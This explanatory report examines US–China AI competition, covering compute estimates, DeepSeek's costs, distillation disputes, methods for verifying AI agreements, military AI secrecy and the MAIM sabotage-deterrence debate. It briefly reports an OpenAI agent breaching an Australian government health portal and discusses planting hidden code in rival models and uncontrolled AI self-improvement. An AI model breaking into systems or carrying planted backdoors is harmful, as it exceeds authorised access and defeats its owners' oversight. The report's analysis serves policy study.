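*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on 500 machines for the research group Epoch AI. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance on the list and China about 15%, but the list covered only 10–20% of the world total. If Chinese owners publicise their machines less than American owners do, China's real share is higher.

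Epoch AI also studies individual sites, using satellite images and building permits. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a good idea of how much power the chips inside can draw. To estimate compute from power, analysts also have to know or guess which chips the site uses. Suppose the images show that a site can supply its chips with 100 megawatts, but not which chips it has. If it has older chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them, it can run about 71,000. If it has newer chips that need 2 kilowatts each but do 2.5 times as much work, it can run 50,000, which do as much work as 125,000 of the older ones.

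Smuggling makes Chinese compute harder to estimate. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000.

Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence. He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. The US government can count the orders fairly well, but they are poor evidence of how good Chinese chips are. A country might order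 few foreign chips because its own are good enough, or to support its chipmakers even though their chips are not good enough.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the $6 million figure

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed almost as well as o1, a similar model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. News outlets reported that R1 had cost less than $6 million to train. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion, as investors worried that developers might need far fewer chips.

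The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek used about 2.79 million hours of chip time for V3's final training run and assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek said in the report that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later priced at $294,000.

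SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Using all of those chips, V3's final training run would have taken 56 hours. SemiAnalysis was also estimating from outside the company, but even with a fifth as many chips the run would have taken less than 12 days.

Some observers mistook the price of one training run for the cost of catching up with American companies. Others had made the opposite mistake of assuming that American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, would keep Chinese developers far behind.

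A count of chips is a poor guide to what a developer can do with them, because training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips a rival had, but missed a year of such progress, would underestimate the chips' effect by a factor of about 2.8. The margin of error for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the factor could be from 1.8 to 5.3.

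### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers owe some of their progress to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely use the technique to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese developers using it on American models without permission.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek later told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the training data for its V3 model included web pages that may contain AI-written text. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16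 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation". The Chinese government called such accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation.

Outsiders cannot determine how much Chinese developers gained from American models' outputs, because American companies hold the records of who used their models and Chinese companies know what they trained on. Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much they helped. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1% of the total, but DeepSeek's research on R1 suggests that even this many could matter. The company turned several smaller models into much stronger reasoners by training them on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The clearest test would be to train the same model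 twice, with and without the American outputs, and only the Chinese developers could do that.

If Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, they can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, and American companies could slow them down by guarding access. Guarding access will do little if the developers depend mainly on their own methods. The United States has so far concentrated on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested, but that the United States might now have to think of model outputs as a form of technology transfer.

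### How far ahead is the United States?

On 26 September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most published measurements show a smaller lead. In January Epoch AI reported that an American model had topped its combined index of test results at every point since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months.

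| Who made the estimate | American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | How long Chinese models took to match American ones on many tests combined |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | 3–6 months | Its V4 model against the best models, on tests it chose |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | The same V4 model, on tests CAISI chose |
| President Trump, September 2026 | At least 12 months, perhaps 18 or 24 | He did not say |

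The first three estimates concern released models, but the gap between the best models each country has also depends on how long developers use their models before releasing them. If China's released models are 8 months behind, and American developers use their best models for 6 months before release while Chinese developers do so for 2, the full gap is 12 months (8 + 6 − 2). Trump and CAISI could therefore both be right, but outsiders cannot measure either country's delay. Trump gave his figure while explaining why the United States should not share its AI with China, and a large lead suited that argument.

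The same gap in months matters more as progress speeds up, because a developer eight months behind then has more to catch up on. The gap also does not measure how many copies of a model each country can run, which depends on its chips.

Experts and commentators disagree about what the gap means, so each government can find support for the belief that suits it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Asia Times (2026) reported that commentators in Chinese state media said Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

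### What a published result can prove

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, but the developer can prove part of what the model can do by publishing a result that others can check. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős thought that, however points were arranged on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified its proof.

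Mathematicians could check the proof from OpenAI's model without the model's weights, its training data or any information about OpenAI's chips. Such a proof is verifiable evidence of ability, because it is much easier to check than to find and a weak model could not have produced it. It does not show who or what found it, but mathematicians had failed to settle the question for 80 years, so OpenAI is unlikely to have passed off a person's work as its model's. The proof also does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost, or what the model can do outside mathematics.

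When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders learn very little. It may have a strong model and want to keep it secret, or may never have tried the model on a famous problem. Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that a rival has such a model, and that a rival with one would publish a striking result within a year 20% of the time. After a year of silence they should still put the chance at

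(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

A company that needs customers has a reason to show off its AI, so its silence may be more informative than a military laboratory's. The laboratory might never publish anything, and then its silence is no evidence at all. Tests of AI can also be harder to detect than tests of missiles. In 1959 American analysts could at least look for Soviet missile tests, which are hard to hide, whereas a developer can test a model inside its own building.

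Some abilities are awkward to demonstrate. For example, a developer that proves its model can break into a well-defended computer system reveals the flaw that the model used. A cryptographic commitment partly solves this problem. The developer describes the flaw in a document and publishes a short code calculated from it. Once someone has repaired the flaw, the developer publishes the document, and anyone can confirm that it matches the code.

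### Training methods and military use

Chinese developers have published a lot about their training methods, for example in DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1. But companies choose what to publish, and outsiders depend on former employees, leaks and spies for the rest.

Military use of AI leaves a few public traces. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. These contracts show what the armed forces ordered but not whether it worked, and the records leave out secret contracts.

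Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, as they did with Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable method can detect in advance what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a thorough inspection could soon be out of date. For example, a software update could let a drone fire without a human operator's approval, even if it needed that approval when inspected, and the drone would look the same.

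### Checking an agreement on AI

No treaty limits what AI the United States and China may build, but researchers have studied how the two countries could verify compliance with one. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, most of which depend on finding, counting or monitoring chips. The table compares the main kinds of proposal.

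| Proposal | What it would detect | How ready it is | What it would reveal to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Large numbers of missing chips | Sales records exist, but no international registry | Who owns how much compute |
| **Location checks** | Chips in a forbidden country | Nvidia has built optional software | Where the chips are |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Undeclared chips at known sites | Possible now, if governments agreed on rules | Layout, security and perhaps customers |
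| **Proofs about training runs** | Declared runs that break the rules | Small experiments only | From very little to the whole model, depending on the method |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secret projects and false declarations | Available now, but unpredictable | Whatever the person knows |

A registry does not have to be perfect. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size takes

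10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer with 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years, and one with 10,000 would need over nine months. A developer with 140,000, the central estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024, would need three weeks. The registry would therefore still be useful if it missed a thousand chips, but not if it missed a hundred thousand. It would also have to include chips made in China, which American sales records do not cover. If methods kept improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years a developer could get the same performance from an eighth of the compute, so the treaty would have to lower its limit repeatedly.

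Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal's round trip cannot have been longer than 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the secret key that identifies it. The check does not show who is renting the chip.

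China already distrusts this kind of technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A full list of data centres and their locations would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and see whether the cabling connected them for one very large training run. They would find it harder to learn what the chips were computing without also seeing things the owner wanted to hide. The trade-off between transparency and security is severe because a data centre may serve hundreds of companies as well as an intelligence agency.

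Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training without watching it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and compare the fingerprints with the developer's records, repeating short stretches of training to confirm that the records were genuine. If the developer had used 1% of its chips for a hidden training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors would need the model and its data to repeat the training, so both governments would have to trust the computers the inspectors used.

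Zero-knowledge proofs might remove that difficulty. These cryptographic methods let a developer prove a statement about its training run without revealing anything else. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, and training a model like that takes a great many steps, so the method is a long way from practical use. A proof about one run also cannot rule out other runs on chips that inspectors do not know about.

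Whistleblowers can report things that instruments can't measure, such as a secret project or an order to falsify records. Their reports may be true, like Vladimir Pasechnik's account of Soviet germ weapons, or invented, like the claims about Iraq by the informant code-named Curveball. A whistleblower's report is therefore most useful when inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

Governments could combine several of these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. The real figure would probably be lower, because a secret data centre could simultaneously defeat every layer that depends on access to the site.

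### The US–China talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have so far discussed much more modest steps. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it.

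Xi then came to Washington for a summit. On 25 September the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage limits what either country may build or gives either country a right to check anything.

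Trump did not want to go further. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters the next day, arguing that a country in the lead does not share. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not slow down. Before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If the United States has better methods than China, it has more to lose from mutual inspections. But without access, Chinese officials have little reason to believe Trump's figure of a year.

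*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents the incident channel would cover and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. An OpenAI agent had already breached an Australian government health portal. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. A country that received a warning through the channel could check it against its own computer records, so the channel could provide verifiable information about incidents, even if it provided none about capabilities.

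On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could compare testing methods without showing each other any models. American and Soviet scientists did something similar when they jointly tried out instruments for monitoring nuclear tests.

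Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American restrictions on chips. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also described a narrower promise, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xi did say publicly that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an attack that a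 person approved may look exactly like one that a machine began by itself.

The two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. No result from it was public by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

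## Military AI and the threat to stop a rival by force

An AI company can show that its model is good at mathematics by publishing a proof the model wrote, and it loses little by doing so. But if an army demonstrates an AI system that breaks into enemy radar networks, the enemy learns which weaknesses to repair. The army could announce the system without demonstrating it, but the enemy would have little reason to believe the announcement, since an army without such a system could make the same one.

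### When secret weapons are worth revealing

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call weapons that depend on secrecy "clandestine capabilities". A hidden way of disabling missiles, for example, may stop working once the enemy knows about it, whereas a new tank would still work. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks. The machine does not deter an attack because the Soviets keep it secret.

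In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it feared that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the United States took years to regain part of its lost tracking ability.

Most earlier scholars thought that states had few reasons to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry gives states more reasons to reveal them, because an advantage brings no political gain if the rival doesn't know about it. In their account, a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could replace and that the rival would struggle to counter.

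Two American decisions from the early 1980s show the extremes of concealing and revealing a secret capability. According to East German intelligence sources, a programme called CANOPY WING was meant to disrupt Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because it had nothing else like it and the Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released its recordings of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Soviet officials were lying. It could risk the release because it had other ways to listen and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

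By these two tests, states should hide most cyber weapons that AI helps them build, since a rival that learns which flaw a weapon exploits can often fix it quickly. That could change if AI makes the weapons easy to replace, because a state whose model finds new flaws every week would lose little by revealing one. A state also loses little by revealing an AI system that plans supply convoys, because knowing about the system does not help a rival stop it.

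A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real but apparently fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020) recommends such partial disclosure, but it also suits states that want to look stronger than they are. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken) points out that disclosures can make a rival spend money countering something it only half understands. A rival that knows this has reason to distrust any demonstration.

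AI is also harder to demonstrate than a missile. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that even the engineers who build AI models cannot fully explain their outputs, and that private companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. A successful test shows that a system worked once, in conditions its owner chose, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy trying to confuse it.

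Secrecy can leave a government unsure of its own strength. The United States restricts knowledge of its most sensitive weapons to a short list of people. Green and Long report that in war games, players not on the list have to trust that these weapons exist and work, and one American participant called them "magic pixie dust".

### What the United States and China believe about each other

Evidence of what the US and Chinese governments think of each other's military AI is mostly indirect. According to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, the Google-owned company whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. This view probably exaggerated Washington's control over AI companies, but it is less of an exaggeration now that the Pentagon has given Anthropic,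 Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

American officials have underestimated Chinese developers at least once. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them, as Jason Ross Arnold recounts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

Some Americans may overestimate China's ambitions. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research that found no support, in Chinese rhetoric or investment, for the view that China was racing to build AGI. China, in turn, may underestimate American progress. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*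 suggests that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. If they are wrong, American progress could catch them by surprise.

These examples concern companies and ambitions, not weapons. Outsiders cannot say whether either country overestimates the other's military AI, because they don't know how good it really is. Americans learned how wrong they had been about Soviet missiles only when satellites photographed the launch sites, but satellite photographs cannot show how good a country's software is.

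American leaders also disagree about what AI can do. OpenAI staff interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), and none felt able to predict AI's effects with confidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers heard both that AI would end the human race and that it could not add four-digit numbers.

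The same paper describes a scenario in which AI makes research on underwater sensors ten times faster by 2030. Ten years later, the sensors would have advanced as much as they would in a century at today's pace, and could threaten missile submarines that navies had built to last for decades. Going by the American record of the 1960s, a country that learned to track its rival's submarines would keep this secret. The rival would then have to guess whether its submarines were still safe.

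### The case for threatening sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

The argument that states would try to stop a rival's AI project starts from the power a state would have if it alone possessed superintelligence. That state could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and perhaps find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use its AI peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore prefer to stop the project early.

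Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states could stop a rival's AI project fairly easily, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable firms.

Escalation begins with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks come next, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply are the last resort. A state would explain these steps in advance so that its rival would recognise a small attack as a warning rather than the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

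MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens a preventive attack, which requires good information about what the rival is building.

The most important warning sign is what MAIM's supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. A state would have to notice a rival starting one, find the computers involved, and distinguish them from data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

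### Can states see enough?

Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to observe, but better algorithms make them a poor guide to progress. A country might buy many chips for a national cloud service and appear to be seeking dominance. It might also make a breakthrough without buying any chips.

A breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do. The work is also spread across many sites. The United States has at least a dozen laboratories developing advanced models, so Chinese spies have a lot to watch, although weak security makes their job easier. American spies face tighter security in China but can examine the many models whose weights Chinese companies publish.

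Spying can make matters worse. An agent who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, so the laboratory's government may mistake monitoring for theft. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to deter the United States, but a government that fears sabotage has a reason to make its AI progress look slower than it is.

### How often an alarm would be false

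Suppose that a state reviews the evidence about its rival at regular intervals, and that the rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5% of these periods. The state's monitoring catches 80% of real bids but also raises an alarm in 10% of the periods without one. Over 1,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real bid** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **No bid** | 95 | 855 | 950 |

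Of the 135 alarms, 95 (about 70%) are false, because most periods contain no bid and so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Catching more real bids would hardly help, because 66% of alarms would still be false even if monitoring caught all 50. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% instead would lower that share to 32%. MAIM therefore depends more on recognising harmless data centres than on spotting every suspicious one.

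An alarm raises the chance of a real bid from 5% to about 30%. In the earlier example of preventive attack, striking meant a loss of 15, and waiting meant a loss of 100 if the rival was arming, so the state attacked once it put that chance above 15%. With the same losses here, it would attack after every alarm and be wrong about 70% of the time. If striking meant a loss of 50 because it might start a larger war, the state would wait for better evidence. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance of a real bid to 77%. But the two sources may not be independent, because one misleading clue, such as a large order of chips, could set off both alarms.

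False alarms also weaken deterrence. If errors in different periods are independent, a state that never makes a bid still has a 65% chance of setting off at least one alarm over ten periods. If each alarm leads to sabotage, holding back does little to protect it.

### Would sabotage work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would if it refused and was attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

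Suppose success would be worth 100 to the state, finishing the programme would cost another 10, and sabotage would work with probability s. Carrying on is then worth

100 × (1 − s) − 10,

which is above zero unless s is greater than 90%. If successful sabotage also did 100 of damage to other things the state valued, a 45% chance would be enough to deter it. But a threat to do that much damage is more likely to start a war, and so harder to believe.

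There are reasons to doubt that sabotage would work 90% of the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks by states with advanced cyber forces have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars. AI developers could also use their own models to find and repair security weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, a state would have only missiles left and might fire one at the wrong data centre. Sabotage also cannot stop improvements in chips and algorithms, which would eventually let developers make the same progress without huge data centres.

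Delaney thinks a determined attacker could still do a lot, because compute is concentrated in a few places and moving it underground or spreading it out would take time and money. An attacker could also plant hidden code in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces. That would be a new form of deterrence by doubt, because the owner might never be able to prove the claim false.

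### Would anyone believe the threat?

American leaders may not believe that China would launch a missile strike on an American data centre, because doing so could start a nuclear war. China has also issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. An AI project may also never cross an obvious threshold, because its owner can add chips and hand over research to AI so gradually that no single step seems worth a war.

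Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is then about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and the combined chance would be 51% if each were 80%, or 12.5% if each were 50%.

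### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Without agreed warnings, a frightened state might attack earlier and harder. They expect recursive self-improvement by AI to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is limited, because a vague threshold is less of a problem when both sides can see how close they are to it. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but a recursion could begin inside a data centre without changing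 how it looks from outside.

Proponents of MAIM argue that it can be useful without stopping a determined rival, in reply to the objection that a state loses no more by being sabotaged than by giving in. The threat might steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, and protecting its data centres would use up money it could have spent on research. If the rival protected them and refused to negotiate, others would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions".

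That last inference is dangerous because a state that only fears sabotage will also protect its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly to discourage attacks on it. If the United States took this advice and China reasoned like Hendrycks and Khoja, China could wrongly infer from a defensive measure that the United States was preparing a bid.

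Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that MAIM would work better with verification, which would reduce false alarms. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept verification, but a state that expects sabotage has more reason to keep the locations of its data centres secret.

### When would a state really attack?

James Fearon doubts MAIM's starting point. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, he argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. A state planning to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan in real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's ports. The attacker could not be confident of destroying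 every weapon, and the risk that a few would survive would be enough to deter it.

If Fearon is right, no country needs to start a war to stop a rival's AI. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what it can do, so a government might attack to prevent something that was never possible. Mueller also gives reasons why China might leave American AI laboratories alone. For example, it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then steal the results and put them to better use.

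Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They conclude that a state can race for it without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project, or think they can win. The first condition contradicts the usual argument for racing, which assumes that rivals understand the stakes. The second is unlikely to hold because a project of that size is hard to keep secret. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the state may lose it.

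A state might lower the risk by convincing rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest think this would be very hard if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. Reassurance is easier when rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and an 80% chance that it would then use it against China. The overall danger is 20%, above the 15% threshold in the earlier example. If American reassurance cut the 80% to 50%, the overall danger would fall to 12.5%, and China would wait.

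The reassurance is hard to make believable. A public promise is credible only if breaking it would hurt whoever made it, and American voters might not punish a president who broke one and gained by it. Even a sincere president cannot bind a successor. A government could instead train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. To confirm this, a rival would have to inspect an unreleased model, and it still could not rule out a second model without the restriction.

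### Deterrence or a race

The advice to race assumes that falling behind is worse than anything the race might cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would raise the risk of war and of losing control of AI, and would make a rival more likely to race. With the payoffs they consider realistic, a state does better by racing only if its rival races too. A state that wrongly believes its rival is racing could therefore start the race.

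They do not reach a firm verdict on MAIM. It could slow AI development and leave more time to make AI safe, but both MAIM and an AI race could lead to nuclear war. They cannot say which risk is greater, and they prefer international cooperation to either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

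Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments careless about safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, because a fast race in secret would give states less time to resolve their doubts and would produce more false alarms.

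### A promise about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently. The statement is a political promise, not a treaty, and it provides for no inspections or penalties.

The joint statement requires little of either side. The United States had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but the joint statement covers only the decision itself. Either country could let AI detect an incoming attack, judge how serious it is, and recommend a response to a leader with a few minutes to choose, and still say that a human was in control. Lonergan notes that the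 United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

Neither country could reliably detect a breach. The relevant software runs on some of each country's most secret computer systems, and, as with other military AI, neither could tell from an attack whether a person had ordered it. A spy or defector might reveal the truth, but the other government would have to decide whether to believe them.

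A state might disclose one kind of breach itself. If it automated its nuclear response to deter a surprise attack, it would have to tell its rival, because a system kept secret, like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, cannot deter. It would not have this reason to disclose a system meant only to speed up its response.

It is unclear whether the 2024 statement still stands. It has no end date, but it did not legally bind Biden's successor. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent described a broader agreement on human involvement in military decisions. That is the closest thing to a renewal, but VOA could not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

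The promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear decisions may last anyway, because both leaders lose little by keeping it. A president who let a machine decide on nuclear war would give up the most important power of the office and risk a software error destroying the country. Each leader therefore has a reason to keep a human in charge even if the other does not.

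## Claims about rivals in the competition between AI companies

A president loses little by keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons, whatever the rival does, but an AI company that holds back a model for more safety tests may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that does not. How cautious a company is willing to be therefore depends partly on how close it believes its competitors are, which it usually cannot check.

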